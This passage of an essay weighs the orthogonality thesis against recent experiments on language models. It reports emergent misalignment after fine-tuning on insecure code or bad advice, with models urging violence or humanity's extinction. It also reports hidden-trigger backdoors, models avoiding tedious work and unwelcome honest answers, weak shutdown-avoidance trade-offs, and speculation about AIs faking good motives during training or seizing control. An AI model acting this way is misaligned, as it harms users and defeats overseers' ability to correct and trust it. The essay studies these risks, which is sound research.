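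The two descriptions can also lead to different behaviour once the traders learn more. If the second trader studies the records, finds that it rains on half of all days and corrects her forecast, umbrellas are worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 to her and ice cream is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. She now stocks ice cream, while the first trader, whose forecast was already right, stays with umbrellas. So when we can test a belief, it matters whether a machine has an odd forecast or an odd preference, even if its behaviour today is the same. Taylor's point is stronger for beliefs that nobody can test.

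She finds the same duality in Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. The story replaces a strange desire with a strange belief, because believing in such aliens is easier to imagine than wanting paperclips for their own sake. But a more intelligent person might revise that belief after thinking harder about whether to trust the aliens. The story shows that we could plan to make paperclips, but not whether the motive would last.

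### Beliefs that never settle

Taylor models an agent with limited computing power using *logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and it works like a betting market. A ticket pays £1 if a statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Simple programs buy and sell the tickets, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. If nobody has calculated a distant digit of pi, a ticket that pays out if the digit is 7 might cost 10p.

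The market corrects inconsistencies. If tickets for a statement and for its opposite cost 60p and 50p, a program can sell both for £1.10 and have to pay out only £1. Programs that detect this keep selling until the two prices add up to £1.

Some statements can't be proved or disproved from the axioms. Two markets may end up with different prices for such a statement, so reasoning doesn't bring every agent to the same beliefs. But the prices still change as each market removes inconsistencies with other statements, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which statements will stay unsettled. Taylor thinks reflection may similarly change values and limit what they can become without leading to a single answer.

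An engineer might avoid this by keeping the goal in a separate program that just counts paperclips. Taylor replies that such simple divisions have a poor record in theoretical work on AI. A powerful search for good strategies may find a program with aims of its own, which then takes control of the system. Researchers call such a program an "optimisation daemon". One commenter was confident that designers could build a kind of immune system against daemons. If they can't, they may be unable to choose the goal their machine ends up with, but the daemon that takes over could still combine great intelligence with a strange goal.

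### When the picture of the world changes

A goal also has to describe what the agent wants in terms of things it thinks exist. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) discussed what happens when an agent replaces its picture of the world, or ontology, with a better one in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. One approach he explored is to look for a translation between the two pictures under which the agent's actions have effects as similar as possible, and then use it to convert the agent's old utilities into new ones.

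The choice of translation can change what the agent does. Suppose a machine looks after a greenhouse and knows only two conditions, warm (worth 1) and cold (worth 0). It then learns that temperature is a scale from 0 to 40 degrees. It might translate "warm" as at least 20 degrees, or as a value that rises steadily from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. Now it must choose between a heater that always produces 16 degrees and one that has an even chance of producing 24 degrees or 0. If it maximizes expected value, it will choose the unpredictable heater under the 20-degree cutoff (0.5 versus 0) and the steady one under the gradual scale (0.4 versus 0.3).

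| Translation of "warm" | Reliable heater | Unreliable heater |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 degrees | 0 | 0.5 |
| Degrees divided by 40 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The machine's old goal doesn't tell it which translation to use, so it could become better informed and then choose either heater.

Taylor says that translating a goal is easy when the new picture only adds detail to the old one, but advances in physics have often done more than that. For example, a machine might want as many paperclips as possible to exist right now. When it learned about relativity, it would find that observers moving at different speeds disagree about what is happening "now" in a distant galaxy. It would have to replace its goal with something similar, such as the total number of paperclips that ever exist. Taylor thinks paperclips are most natural as a goal at around human intelligence, because less intelligent minds may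 lack the concept and more intelligent ones may find it an awkward way to divide up the world.

She is not convinced that there is a satisfactory way to rescue old values after such a change. A commenter thought the lack of a solution so far was very weak evidence that none exists. Even without a solution, such a change might not alter a paperclip maximiser's goal by much. Whichever definition of a paperclip it settled on, it would probably still fill space with bits of metal, and people would be no better off. How old values are translated could matter more for a machine with a good goal, because a "person" is harder to define than a paperclip when minds can merge or copy themselves.

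Reflection can also change values without any new discovery about the world. Taylor observes that people who think for a long time about ethics and identity tend to notice symmetries (cases that are alike in every way that seems to matter) and adjust their values to treat them alike. Someone may believe that surviving depends on keeping the same atoms, then learn that two atoms of the same kind in the same state are physically indistinguishable, and stop caring which ones are in their body. This change is hard to describe as finding a better means to an unchanged goal.

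The human evidence is suggestive, but people who spend years on such questions may already have had an unusual liking for consistency. A machine that valued only the paperclips from its own factory could recognise that other paperclips were identical and still not value them. It would extend its goal to them only if it already wanted to treat like cases alike.

### Values as a guide to what matters

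*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) argues from the limits of computation that useful intelligence needs a rich set of values. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, it describes an animal's senses and feelings as "vicarious selectors", which stand in for natural selection by rejecting harmful actions before they kill the animal. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter berries will spit out many poisonous ones. Its dislike is a value that also serves as a prediction that the berry would make it ill. The paper's argument is similar to Railton's idea that moral sensitivity shares a root with general learning, but it covers values of every kind.

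According to the paper, animals never combine all these reactions into one score. A hungry animal may approach food, then hear a twig crack and run away because fear has taken over from hunger. On this view, such shifts are an advantage, because competing values keep the animal from pursuing any one aim to extremes.

Without values to direct its attention, an agent would face the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have about 4 × 10^88 sequences to consider. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, rust, burrowing rodents and much else. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would create more rust. The paper concludes that a machine with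 one rigid goal could never plan well enough to exterminate humanity.

It contrasts this machine with language models, which learn what is relevant and what is acceptable at the same time, from human writing. The paper argues that if someone asked such a model to design a paperclip factory, the idea of using people as raw material would be too implausible ever to come up. On this view, the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they got their knowledge and their values from the same training.

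The paper is right that no agent can consider everything, but its own chess example shows how a single goal can be enough to guide an agent's attention. Chess programs aim only to win, and they beat every human player by learning which moves deserve attention, without examining 4 × 10^88 sequences. A paperclip machine could likewise learn to consider rust and the price of steel and ignore whatever didn't affect production. It could also be dangerous without a complete list of obstacles, as human conquerors have been.

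The argument about language models is more persuasive because it concerns systems that people have built. But human writing contains murderers' plans as well as condemnations of murder, so a system that learns from it could become able to produce both. And even if a system's knowledge and values have the same origin, later training could change one much more than the other.

### Learning from intermediate aims

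Taylor has since given a simpler example from the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and can eventually defeat a dragon. Training a learning agent to beat the game by rewarding it only for doing so fails in practice, while agents that are also rewarded for exploring and finding new resources do much better.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose winning takes 20 stages in a row, and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of getting through each one. It would win about once in 10^20 games, so if it were rewarded only for winning, it would almost never get a reward to learn from. If it were rewarded for each stage and mastered each one before moving on, it would need about ten attempts per stage to get its first reward there, or about 200 in all.

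Taylor concludes that under this kind of training, some goals make an agent more capable than other goals do. An agent that values exploration is more likely to beat the game than one that values only beating it. She suggests that evolution did something similar when it gave us hunger and curiosity instead of a direct desire to spread our genes. She thinks almost none of the designs we meet in practice make all goals equally easy, though some design may.

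This is good evidence against the strong form of orthogonality for trained agents. It is weaker evidence of a limit on what people could train machines to do, because designers choose the intermediate rewards to suit the task. They could reward a machine for mining ore, then for making steel, then for bending wire. But the machine might come to value the stages themselves, which would be an example of what Land described. A machine that valued exploring and collecting resources for their own sake might spread through the galaxies with no further purpose for what it collected.

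Designers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a point when it reaches a stage and taking the point away if it goes back. The agent then gains nothing by repeating a stage, so its best strategy is still to win. But this can't guarantee what the agent will value in situations unlike its training.

### One end point, several or very many

Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, which is almost Land's view, though she admits that it is unclear what the number measures. One reader suggested 60 degrees. These angles would mean correlations of 0.999 and 0.5 by the cosine rule applied earlier to Aaronson's angle. But even a perfect correlation wouldn't make the goals of intelligent machines good. If machines always cared more about collecting energy as they became more intelligent, we could predict their goals from their intelligence, but the correlation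 would put us in more danger.

A commenter argued that designing an AI's values is as important as ever if mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some are acceptable to us. Taylor thought this overstated our influence. She argued that we can't just hand our present values to a superintelligence, because they would have to survive translation into ideas we don't yet have. She compared this to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current is as foolish as giving up steering. She preferred to concentrate on modest increases in intelligence and their effects on people now. The commenter replied that nobody can yet rule out a good method of translation, so we should keep our options open.

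Much of this disagreement is about how many different goals an AI could settle on if its goals change. The table fills in the picture of these possible endpoints that Häggström took from Armstrong.

| Possible end points | What this would look like | What the starting goal decides |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every AI comes to want more intelligence (Land) or accepts the true morality | Nothing, once the goal has settled |
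| Several | AIs collect around a few different goals | Which of these goals an AI reaches |
| Very many | Almost any goal can be stable (Bostrom) | Nearly everything |
| None | The goal never stops changing | The early period, and perhaps the direction of change |

Taylor's thesis rules out a single end point but doesn't specify how many there are. Häggström adds that even a true morality might allow more than one end point, if it left some choices open and different AIs broke ties differently.

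If reflection can lead to several end points, how much an AI's starting goal matters depends on where that goal lies. Suppose goals lie on a line from 0 to 100, and reflection carries every goal below 50 to a bad end point at 10 and every goal above 50 to a good one at 90. Moving the starting goal from 5 to 45 then makes no difference in the long run, because both lead to 10, while moving it from 49 to 51 changes the end point from bad to good.

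Nobody knows whether real goals behave like this, or where the boundaries would be. If they do, copying our own values as closely as possible may not be the safest plan. Suppose our values are at 55 and our methods can miss the target by up to 20 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If we aim at 55, the AI will start somewhere between 35 and 75 and have a 37.5% chance of ending up at the bad end point. If we aim at 75, it will start between 55 and 95 and always reach the good one.

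## What experiments on trained language models show about capability and values

Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this dispute on language models, which learn to predict human writing and which developers then train to act as assistants. Three kinds of result would count as evidence. If two models had the same abilities but different goals, their abilities could not have determined their goals. If goals changed in a regular way as models became more capable, capability and goals would be linked somehow. If nobody could change a model's goals without making it less capable, that would count against the strong form of orthogonality.

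Each kind of result is easy to misread. Training that makes a model malicious may also damage its abilities, so researchers have to measure both. Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training data and methods, so a trend in their values may have little to do with intelligence. Researchers also have to infer a language model's goals from what it writes and does, because it has no separate utility function to look up. A model that writes like a villain may be aiming at harm or may only be continuing in a villain's voice.

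### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training, known as fine-tuning, on computer code with security holes. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Betley's team called the phenomenon *emergent misalignment*.

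How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the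 effect can't just be safety training wearing off.

The OpenAI team also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by giving a reasoning model higher scores for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suggested that the training was drawing on something the model already contained. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns. They named the most influential pattern the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it would behave afterwards.

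The models seem to have learned something like "be the sort of character who would write this" as well as how to write bad code. If so, a trained model's values are linked, and a developer who changes one kind of conduct may change many others, which would make it hard to choose a model's goals one at a time. This result does not show that values depend on ability, because the links are between kinds of conduct.

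Later studies have reproduced the effect but found it less consistent than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 publicly downloadable models on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, then had them complete 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began with a betrayal by a trusted person. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. However, only two of the 12 models became significantly worse in both of two training runs, and three more did so in one run.

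Other teams have reported very different rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. In *Position* (2026), Gupta and colleagues got rates of about 5% after training on data that expressed aesthetic or scatological preferences and contained nothing malicious. They note that another team had reported 4% after training on insecure code. Many kinds of odd training may therefore produce a low rate of bad answers, whether or not the examples are harmful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the changes were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples.

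### What happened to ability

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes models malicious only by making them worse at everything. If it did, we would learn little from it about whether goals and abilities can vary independently. The study trained copies of two small models on answers to questions about health, careers and cars. Some copies learned from answers that another model had written while playing an evil character, and others from answers that were merely wrong. The evil character's answers made the models much more malicious but hardly changed their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The wrong answers lowered their scores and produced almost no malice.

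Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 evil answers to questions that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to questions without one. The models behaved well unless they saw the trigger. The same network, with the same knowledge, could therefore act on two sets of values, though this may be more like an actor changing roles than an agent changing its values.

The broadest test so far comes from Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment, and left out questions on the subject of the training. For each kind, they compared the rate before and after:

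shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A rise from 20% to 40% gives a shift of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the model has moved a quarter of the way from its old rate to the worst possible rate, 100%. Matched training on good answers to the same questions produced shifts close to zero. The table shows each model's average over the 13 datasets, with changes in percentage points in the last two columns.

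| Model | Shift in bad conduct | Change in exam scores | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

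Exam scores stayed within two points of where they had been in six of the eight models, which suggests that the models' values changed while their ability stayed the same. Qwen3-8B is a less clear case. It did slightly better in the exams but gave far fewer coherent answers to the questions about conduct (last column), so it lost some ability that the exams didn't measure.

In the clearest case, Gemma-4-31B hardly changed in its exam scores, coherence or most of its conduct, but its shift for deception was 0.425. If it had been deceptive in half of the deception tests before training, a shift of that size would make it deceptive in about 71% of them afterwards. The exact figure may not hold up, because other language models judged the answers and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

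The two newest models changed least. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their method had less effect on one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual architecture left much of the network untouched, so the result may not mean that newer models are harder to corrupt. They found no clear connection between a model's size and how far its conduct shifted, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to insecure code. These findings may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect only in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest model in the table has 70 billion.

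Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at regular intervals during training and found that the models learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. By stopping early, they could avoid the misalignment and keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. The OpenAI team needed only about 200 harmless examples to undo the effects of training on insecure code. So few examples are unlikely to have rebuilt a model's general abilities, which suggests that the model had kept most of them throughout.

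These results count against the idea that nobody can change a model's values or its abilities without ruining the other. They don't go as far as the orthogonality thesis, because the new values were familiar human vices rather than an alien goal such as maximizing paperclips. They also concern which combinations of values and abilities are possible more than which ones developers are likely to produce, a distinction that critics of the thesis have emphasized since its early days.

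### Do preferences become more coherent and more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a regular change in values as ability grows. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order to allow for models that favour the first option.

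From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much it fluctuates:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the number in brackets into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, that number is 0.6 and the model should choose x about 73% of the time. When utilities estimated from some of the choices also predict the rest, the model is choosing as if it had one consistent ranking.

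The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. They also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. These results fit Taylor's obliqueness thesis that agents tend to become more consistent as they become more intelligent.

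The models' preferences also became more alike as their exam scores rose. Mazeika and colleagues think the likely reason is that the models had learned from much of the same writing, so the similarity may not show that intelligence leads to moral truth. More capable models did tend to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which fits that view, but some of the models' other preferences don't look like moral truth. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

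One test relates to Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues had models evaluate descriptions of futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to rate such a future poorly if the preference was strong. However, the models were only choosing between sentences, and the researchers do not claim that they would resist retraining. The researchers did retrain one model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered.

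In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten developers start work on whichever task they chose, because choices people have to live with are more informative than the preferences they state. A model might have to choose between alphabetizing 40 words or 80, or between writing 40 crossword clues or 80. Models avoided extra work more when it was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

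More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between ability and rate of cycles on a set of general questions. Part of this may be because some weaker models often chose whichever option came first, which produces cycles by accident. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 on the general questions but only −0.25 on a set of professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

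The evidence that different models have similar preferences is also mixed. Their rankings of types of question were similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models, but for professional tasks it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and some pairs had almost nothing in common. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative, and memory and attention were the favourite themes. When they had web access and could run programs, their choices differed more: Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models with similar preferences among questions may still act quite differently when given some freedom, so similar rankings are a poor guide to how they would use the resources of a galaxy.

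### From ranking outcomes to pursuing them

A paperclip maximiser works harder when doing so will produce more paperclips. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models likewise work harder for outcomes they say they prefer.

The researchers first repeated the preference tests on seven models and found consistent rankings, which predicted an average of 94% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who knew nothing about the prizes then compared the entries written for high-ranked outcomes with those written for low-ranked ones.

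If the rankings worked as motives, the version with the better prize should usually have won. It won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because a direct appeal to make an effort produced the better version 76.8% of the time. The consequences did affect the models' work. When the prize was money for something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no sponsor.

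For the harmful prizes, Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training affected the quality of the models' work, whereas their preferences about countries, religions, animals and policies did not. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently even if the ranking hardly affects what it does, while other dispositions do affect its conduct. Bostrom's argument needs a goal that drives action over long periods, and consistent answers to questions are weak evidence of such a goal.

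In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play a game in which earning the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. A model with a stable dislike of shutdown should give up more points as the threat grows. GPT-5 made only weak, unstable trade-offs to avoid shutdown and deletion, and none to avoid increased oversight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model and the subject. It recommends treating them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof that the system has a stable utility function.

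Patience matters here because an agent that heavily discounts the future has little reason to send probes to other galaxies. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted future money along a smooth curve similar to people's, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen3 models more closely and found extreme, inconsistent impatience with no stable preference behind it. The results may differ partly because Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis.

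### A steady wrong goal or a hot mess

When a capable model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing a wrong goal, or it may just be making a mess of things. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model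 and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same science question, the longer ones were much less consistent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

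The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Both bias and variance fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster, meaning that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. From these results, the researchers predict that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

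If that held at every level of ability, Bostrom's argument would face a problem, because an agent would have to keep pursuing the same goal for a very long time to fill the reachable universe with any one thing. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. For example, a hypothetical small model with a bias² of 20 and a variance of 20 has an error-incoherence of 50%. A large one with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4 has an error-incoherence of 80%, but only an eighth of the small model's total error.

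Averaging can also reduce variance. Averaging ten independent attempts would cut the large model's variance to a tenth, or 0.4, and its error-incoherence to about 29%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect on science questions. They doubt it would help much with actions in the world, since a machine usually can't undo one attempt and try again. The machine could still compare many plans before acting, and a patient agent with no rivals would have plenty of time for this.

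Erratic results don't show that an agent has no steady goal. A weak chess player may lose differently every game while always wanting to win. The tasks in Hägele and colleagues' study also mostly had right answers that matched what developers had trained the models to produce, so a consistently wrong goal had little chance to appear. Hägele and colleagues accept this. They think that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models get better at everything else. In September 2026, Anthropic reported something closer to steady pursuit of a goal. Its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents found that capable models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks, with no evidence of goals beyond them.

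### Would alien motives be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers will not get the goals they aim for. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", implicitly covers why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things. Carlsmith (2025) sets out the reasoning in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Training rewards behaviour, so it will produce whatever drives happen to lead to rewarded behaviour during training. Those drives may be nothing like ours, and they could lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system or in situations unlike those in training.

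The experiments give this view some support. Developers reward models for doing dull work, but the models in *AI Revealed Preferences* avoided it when they could. However, an aversion to tedium isn't very alien, and emergent misalignment also looks familiar. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the internal patterns behind it to a sample of a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. When these models become misaligned, they seem to draw on characters that people invented.

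Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a model may play a human character for entirely nonhuman reasons, as an actor can play a miser without caring about money. The experiments can't rule this out, because they reveal a model's behavior much better than the reasons behind it. The influence of human writing may also depend on how developers currently build AI. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, with little human text, might have much stranger motives.

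Carlsmith grants that the drives may be alien but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. Alien drives would be a serious problem in a machine that pursued some long-term outcome as hard as it could, since even a small flaw in its goal might be disastrous. He thinks we shouldn't build such machines and should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely. The most important motives for this are those that make an AI turn down chances to go rogue, such as an opportunity to copy itself out of its developer's control. These motives apply to the AI's actions rather than to the distant future. They don't have to resemble human honesty or loyalty, as long as they make the AI behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

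He compares this with image-recognition software, which can mistake one object for another because of changes that would never fool a person. The software evidently doesn't see as we do, but it is reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI's peculiar reason for refusing to seize a power station would not change the fact that it refused.

An AI with no long-term goal of its own wouldn't fill the galaxies with anything unless someone told it to, and the outcome would then depend largely on the values of whoever gave the instructions. The AI's own values would still matter, but mainly because they would determine which instructions it carried out and which opportunities it refused.

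Fine-tuning experiments show how this could go wrong. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can weaken a model's refusal to do harm in areas unrelated to code. The models with a hidden trigger behaved well on every ordinary input, so testing them without the trigger would give a false sense of security. But the OpenAI team easily reversed the damage from fine-tuning, which suggests that developers who notice a problem in a present-day model may be able to fix it.

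Carlsmith sees several dangers. An AI that cares at least partly about long-term results may look for the nearest option that its scruples don't forbid. If it won't lie, for instance, it might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. It might also pretend to have good motives during training. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation, including the first one where a mistake would be fatal. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, but he says that if machines are smarter than we are and have strange drives, relying on them to refuse power is extremely dangerous.

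He hopes such AIs could help people make the next generation safe. Eventually, they would help choose the values of their successors, or their own. In the experiments so far, only researchers have changed a model's values, by training it or adjusting its internal activity. No superintelligent system has yet had the chance to examine and rewrite its own goals.
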